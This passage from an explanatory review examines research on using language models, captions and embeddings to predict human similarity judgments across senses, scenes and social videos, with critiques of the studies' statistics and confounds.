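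These cases are contrived, since nobody hides coded pixels in a real dataset. Dujmović and colleagues reply that natural categories create similar coincidences. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an airplane, so a model that uses any one of these features will get much of the matrix right.

In the preprint, Marjieh and colleagues found that the difference in loudness between two speech recordings alone predicted their emotional similarity with a correlation of 0.43, better than 25 of the 36 speech networks. For the voice ratings, average pitch alone reached 0.41, and a standard set of 88 acoustic features reached 0.49, higher than every network.

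Marjieh and colleagues suggest that loudness reflects how intense an emotion is. If so, listeners may use it, and a network that tracks loudness would share part of what people do. But loudness can't separate an angry shout from a delighted one. A network with a score of 0.43 might have learned a good deal about emotion, or it might only measure loudness, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. Setting all the recordings to the same volume and collecting the ratings again would help to find out.

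The objection is more serious for the preprint's question than for the final paper's. The preprint treats the scores as evidence of how human-like a model's representations are, but a coincidental pattern in the material could also produce high scores. A researcher who only wants to predict ratings for more recordings from the same collection does not need to know why the prediction works. The reason matters when the material changes. Dujmović and colleagues showed with simulated data that two systems can agree closely on birds and bicycles and hardly at all on dogs and airplanes. Similarly, a prediction that depends on loudness would fail on recordings from a studio that evens out the volume.

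## Later tests of language as a stand-in for human judgments (2024 to 2026)

In the 2023 study, every description that worked well came from people. GPT-3 replaced human work only in the last step, and software-generated captions predicted similarity judgments poorly. Researchers have since used better models to try again to reduce the human work, and tested more directly whether a caption can stand in for the picture it describes.

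### Asking a language model directly

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of items from six sensory datasets. Instead of human descriptions, the models received only a short specification of each item, such as a frequency for a tone or a hex code (the six-character code used on web pages) for a colour. Each prompt explained the task, showed three pairs with their human ratings as examples, and left the rating of the target pair blank. The team averaged ten ratings per pair from each model.

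Four datasets came from older publications, which may have been in the models' training data. The team collected the pitch ratings from 55 online participants and the consonant ratings from 64, so the models could not have memorised them.

| Sense | Items | Best GPT model | Correlation with people (r) | Reliability of the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
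| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | not available |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 | not available |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | not available |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | not available |

The correlations were highest where a physical measurement specifies the item. The loudness tones ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and the difference in decibels between two tones should already predict much of how often people confuse them. For pitch, the difference in frequency is not enough to predict similarity, because people hear two tones an octave apart, one with twice the frequency of the other, as especially alike. The models' ratings also had a peak at the octave. To check that GPT-4 was not relying on a memorised table of musical notes, the team shifted each frequency slightly off its note, and the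 correlation stayed high, at 0.95.

Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as on par with human performance on the two new datasets because its correlations are close to the reliabilities. The proper limit for r, however, is the square root of the reliability. GPT-4 came close to that limit for pitch (about 0.97) but fell well short for consonants (0.79).

GPT-4's advantage over the older models was about the same for colour as for pitch, taste and consonants, although OpenAI trained it on images as well as text. The gain in r over the average of the other models was 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants, with no gain for loudness or timbre. The team credits richer training on text. The evidence is indirect because the models differ in many other ways, but it gives no sign that training on images helped with vision in particular. Showing GPT-4 images of the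 colours gave a correlation of 0.77, below the 0.84 from hex codes. However, the prompts with images had no example ratings, and the team could collect only one rating per pair.

Another check with colours bears more closely on the 2023 method. GPT-4 scored 0.79 when the team replaced each hex code with the nearest standard colour name, but 0.53 when they used tags that 17 people had produced through STEP-Tag. Human descriptions were therefore a poor substitute for an exact specification. Photographs and videos have no comparable code, so researchers must choose between a description and the image itself.

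The team also tested whether the language of the prompt matters. People and models named 330 colours in English and in Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. GPT-4 made this distinction when prompted in Russian. The team measured how closely its colour groupings matched people's, using an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, while two separate experiments with English speakers matched each other at about 0.73. A language model may therefore help with comparisons between cultures, but results from two well-documented languages are weak evidence of how it would perform in languages with few written records.

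### Judging captions instead of pictures

Predicting similarity from text assumes that people would judge the descriptions much as they judge the pictures. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, tested this without a language model. They had 63 people arrange 100 photographs of everyday scenes on a screen, placing similar ones close together. In a separate session at least a week apart, the same people arranged 100 captions, one for each photograph. The researchers had made each caption by combining the most frequent words and phrases from five crowdworkers' captions.

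The two similarity matrices, averaged over all participants, had a rank correlation of 0.781. One person's arrangement of the photographs and another's arrangement of the captions correlated at only 0.161 on average. Both figures can hold if people agree only weakly even about the same material. A rough calculation from them suggests that two people's arrangements of the same kind of material would correlate at about 0.19, so replacing pictures with captions reduced agreement only slightly. By the same calculation, the two average matrices would correlate at about 0.83 without noise.

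The agreement was also present in the first session, before anyone had seen the other version, so it did not depend on people remembering the photographs when they read the captions. But the choice of photographs favoured agreement, because the 100 scenes were selected from a set of 515 to differ as much as possible in the meaning of their captions. Photographs of similar scenes, such as 100 kitchens, would have been a harder test.

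Simkova and colleagues compared people's judgments of the photographs and of the captions with caption embeddings and with a vision network trained to predict those embeddings from the photographs. The network matched the judgments of photographs better than the caption embeddings did, while the two matched the judgments of captions equally well. The researchers suggest that, even with these scenes, people who see a photograph also use perceptual detail that the caption doesn't mention.

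### Captions without human writers

If captions preserve most of what people use to compare scenes, having a machine write them would further reduce the human work needed. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) tried machine-written captions in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, mainly to predict brain activity but also to predict similarity judgments. Their data came from eight people who had viewed photographs in a brain scanner and had also arranged 100 of them by similarity. These are probably the same 100 scenes that Simkova and colleagues used.

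Five vision-language models each wrote a factual description of every photograph in at most two sentences. For comparison, the researchers randomly chose one human caption per photograph from MS COCO, a large collection of images captioned by crowdworkers. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and treated lower perplexity as greater fluency.

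| Source of the captions | Average words | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (MS COCO) | 11 | 134 |
| LLaVA OneVision | 13 | 39 |
| Phi-4 | 11 | 50 |
| Pixtral | 31 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28 | 19 |
| Molmo | 37 | 13 |

The team then embedded every caption with five language models trained only on text. BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 learned mainly by predicting words. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding had further training on tasks such as judging whether two texts mean the same thing.

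All five kinds of machine caption agreed with the human arrangements significantly better than the crowdworkers' captions did. The best combinations, Pixtral or Qwen2.5-VL captions with one of the two specialised embedding models, also beat every vision model in the comparison. Pixtral captions embedded with Qwen3 came close to the ceiling's lower estimate, which is how well one participant's arrangement correlates with the average of the other seven.

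This reverses the 2023 result on automatic captions. Researchers no longer need to pay people to describe ordinary photographs. The five captioning models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do even better.

The embedding model also mattered. With the crowdworkers' captions, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 all scored significantly below Qwen3. Further training on sentence meaning seems to have helped, as with SimCSE in the 2023 paper. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) gives some separate support for using embeddings to compare descriptions. In it, 20 people rated the similarity of pairs of scene descriptions, and similarities from GPT and Gemini embeddings agreed with individual raters better than the raters agreed with one another. This is an easy standard to meet, because a single person's ratings contain noise that a good prediction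 doesn't.

The reason the machine captions did better is less certain. Length can't be the whole explanation. Longer captions mention more of the scene, but Phi-4's were as short as the crowdworkers' and still did better. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect that tired or unmotivated workers wrote less fluent captions. Perplexity, which measures how hard text is for a language model to predict, can't settle this because it tends to be low for machine-written text whatever its quality.

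The human captions were also at a disadvantage because the comparison used only one per photograph. When the researchers averaged the embeddings of all five MS COCO captions, predictions of brain activity improved to about the level of those from a single machine caption. They don't report the same check for similarity judgments. The 2023 study pooled about 15 captions per image, so machine captions may not outperform human descriptions collected in that way.

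The claim about vision models is similarly narrow. The comparison included two designs, ResNet-50 and ViT, each trained in three ways, whereas the 2023 study tested 569 image models. For each participant, the researchers used the layer of each model that agreed best with that participant's judgments. This favours models with more layers to choose from, and the researchers took only a handful from ResNet-50.

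A researcher with no human ratings could not choose a layer in this way. Agreement peaked at intermediate layers rather than at the last layer, which would be the obvious default. In the two specialised embedding models, the peak came shortly after a rise in intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Calculating this number requires no human judgments, so it might help researchers choose a layer, although Bavaresco and colleagues did not test it for that purpose.

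Automatic captioning also changes what the comparison between words and vision means, because a system that captions a photograph and then embeds the caption takes the photograph as its input, just as a perceptual model does. Its success shows that two sentences can preserve most of the information people used to arrange these scenes, but not that a system without vision could have done as well.

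### Captions as a training signal

Garcia and Isik (2025, revised 2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, compared human similarity judgments with caption similarity as data for training a model. They showed 245 people sets of three short videos, each of two people interacting, and asked which was the odd one out. They collected 49,484 judgments on 250 videos. Another 150 people had written one-sentence captions for the videos, about six per video.

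The researchers used 200 videos for training and 50 for testing. Without further training, the best text model, a version of MPNet applied to the human captions, explained more of the variance in the test judgments (R-squared 0.134) than the best video model, X3D-M (0.124). They compare this with the earlier finding that caption embeddings often outperform vision models. They cite the six-modalities paper for that finding, but it comes from "Words are all you need?". The six-modalities paper mainly used GPT models to rate pairs directly.

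MPNet beat X3D-M by a small margin and was the only one of 22 text models to do so. The text and video models had nearly equal median scores. Captions were a strong baseline here only with the right embedding model.

Garcia and Isik then adjusted less than 2% of the parameters of several video models to fit the human choices. Suppose that people judged videos i and j to be more alike and k to be the odd one out. The training penalty is

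max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2),

where d is one minus the cosine similarity. If d(i, j) is 0.5 and d(i, k) is 0.6, the penalty is 0.1, and it disappears once k is at least 0.2 farther from i than j is. Six times in each pass through the data, a second penalty compared the model's distances among 24 videos with the human ones, to improve the overall arrangement as well as the individual choices.

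As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with MPNet instead of human judges, using the similarity of the captions to pick the odd one out.

| Model | Additional training | R-squared | Odd-one-out choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet on captions | none | 0.134 | 70.4% |
| X3D-M | none | 0.124 | 68.5% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | none | 0.058 | 63.9% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | caption similarity | 0.123 | 67.2% |
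| V-JEPA 2.1 | human judgments | 0.165 | 70.7% |
| V-JEPA 2, a larger model | human judgments | 0.172 | 71.7% |

The fair comparison is between the three versions of V-JEPA 2.1. Training on caption similarity produced about 60% of the improvement that training on human judgments did, which is a lot from roughly 1,200 sentences, the captions of the 200 training videos. But a network that copied MPNet perfectly would score only 0.134, which limits how much training on caption similarity can help. The same network scored above that limit when it was trained on human judgments.

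Training on human judgments also seems to have given the network information that captions lack. After this training, V-JEPA 2.1 explained 4% of the variance that MPNet did not, up from 2%. Its embeddings also became better at predicting how positive, how intense and how unequal in power the interactions were, although the training data contained no ratings of these qualities. Training on caption similarity did not reproduce the gains on four of the five qualities tested. The exception was whether the people were communicating, which captions often state with words such as "talking".

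The size of the advantage is uncertain because it was measured with only 368 judgments, each comparing three test videos. These judgments cover 637 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with fewer than two judgments per covered pair on average. In a resampling test, the 95% interval for V-JEPA 2.1 after training on human judgments ran from 0.109 to 0.216, which includes MPNet's score. In the odd-one-out task itself, the trained network beat MPNet by one choice out of 368.

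Having so few judgments also limits how much of the variance any model can explain. Garcia and Isik put this limit at an R-squared of 0.213 and conclude that their best model explains 81% of what it could. But 0.213 is the square of the estimated reliability, which is about 0.46, and the limit on R-squared is the reliability itself. The true limit may be a little below 0.46, because the estimate excludes pairs with only one judgment, but the best model is probably still much further from it than 81% suggests.

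### Using cheap estimates to measure and increase alignment

Sucholutsky and colleagues distinguish measuring representational alignment from increasing it. Cheap similarity estimates can help with both. They cite the 2023 paper as progress on datasets too large for similarity experiments. With a predicted similarity matrix for thousands of images, a researcher could compare many networks on images that nobody has rated.

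Testing networks against a similarity matrix built from captions risks circularity. A network trained on captions, such as CLIP, may agree with the matrix for reasons unrelated to human judgments. Machine-written captions increase this risk because the captioning model and the network being tested may share training data. Checking the ranking of the networks still requires a sample of human ratings.

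Predicted similarities can also help choose that sample. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe studies that pick out the items on which two models disagree most and then test people on them. A set of 1,000 videos has 499,500 pairs, and a researcher could collect ratings for the few hundred where the text model and the video model differ most. These ratings would better distinguish the two models than ratings of random pairs would, but they would not give a fair estimate of either model's overall accuracy.

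One of the survey's examples of increasing alignment used human odd-one-out choices on images of 1,854 objects to adjust the embeddings of vision networks. The adjusted networks agreed better with people and also performed better on other vision tasks. The choices came from a collection of 1.46 million judgments, so a cheaper source would be valuable. Garcia and Isik's results suggest training on caption similarity first and then using human judgments for what captions miss, but they don't report testing the two in sequence.

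Greater agreement with people does not always improve a model in other ways. In one study that Sucholutsky and colleagues discuss, models with very high or very low alignment learned new tasks from a few examples better than models in between. Two systems can represent things similarly and still behave differently. Sucholutsky and colleagues add that anyone who trains a model to match people must decide which people. Garcia and Isik's judges came from a single US university's research pool and were 19.5 years old on average. With caption similarity, the choice is harder to see because it depends partly on who wrote the text used to train the embedding model.
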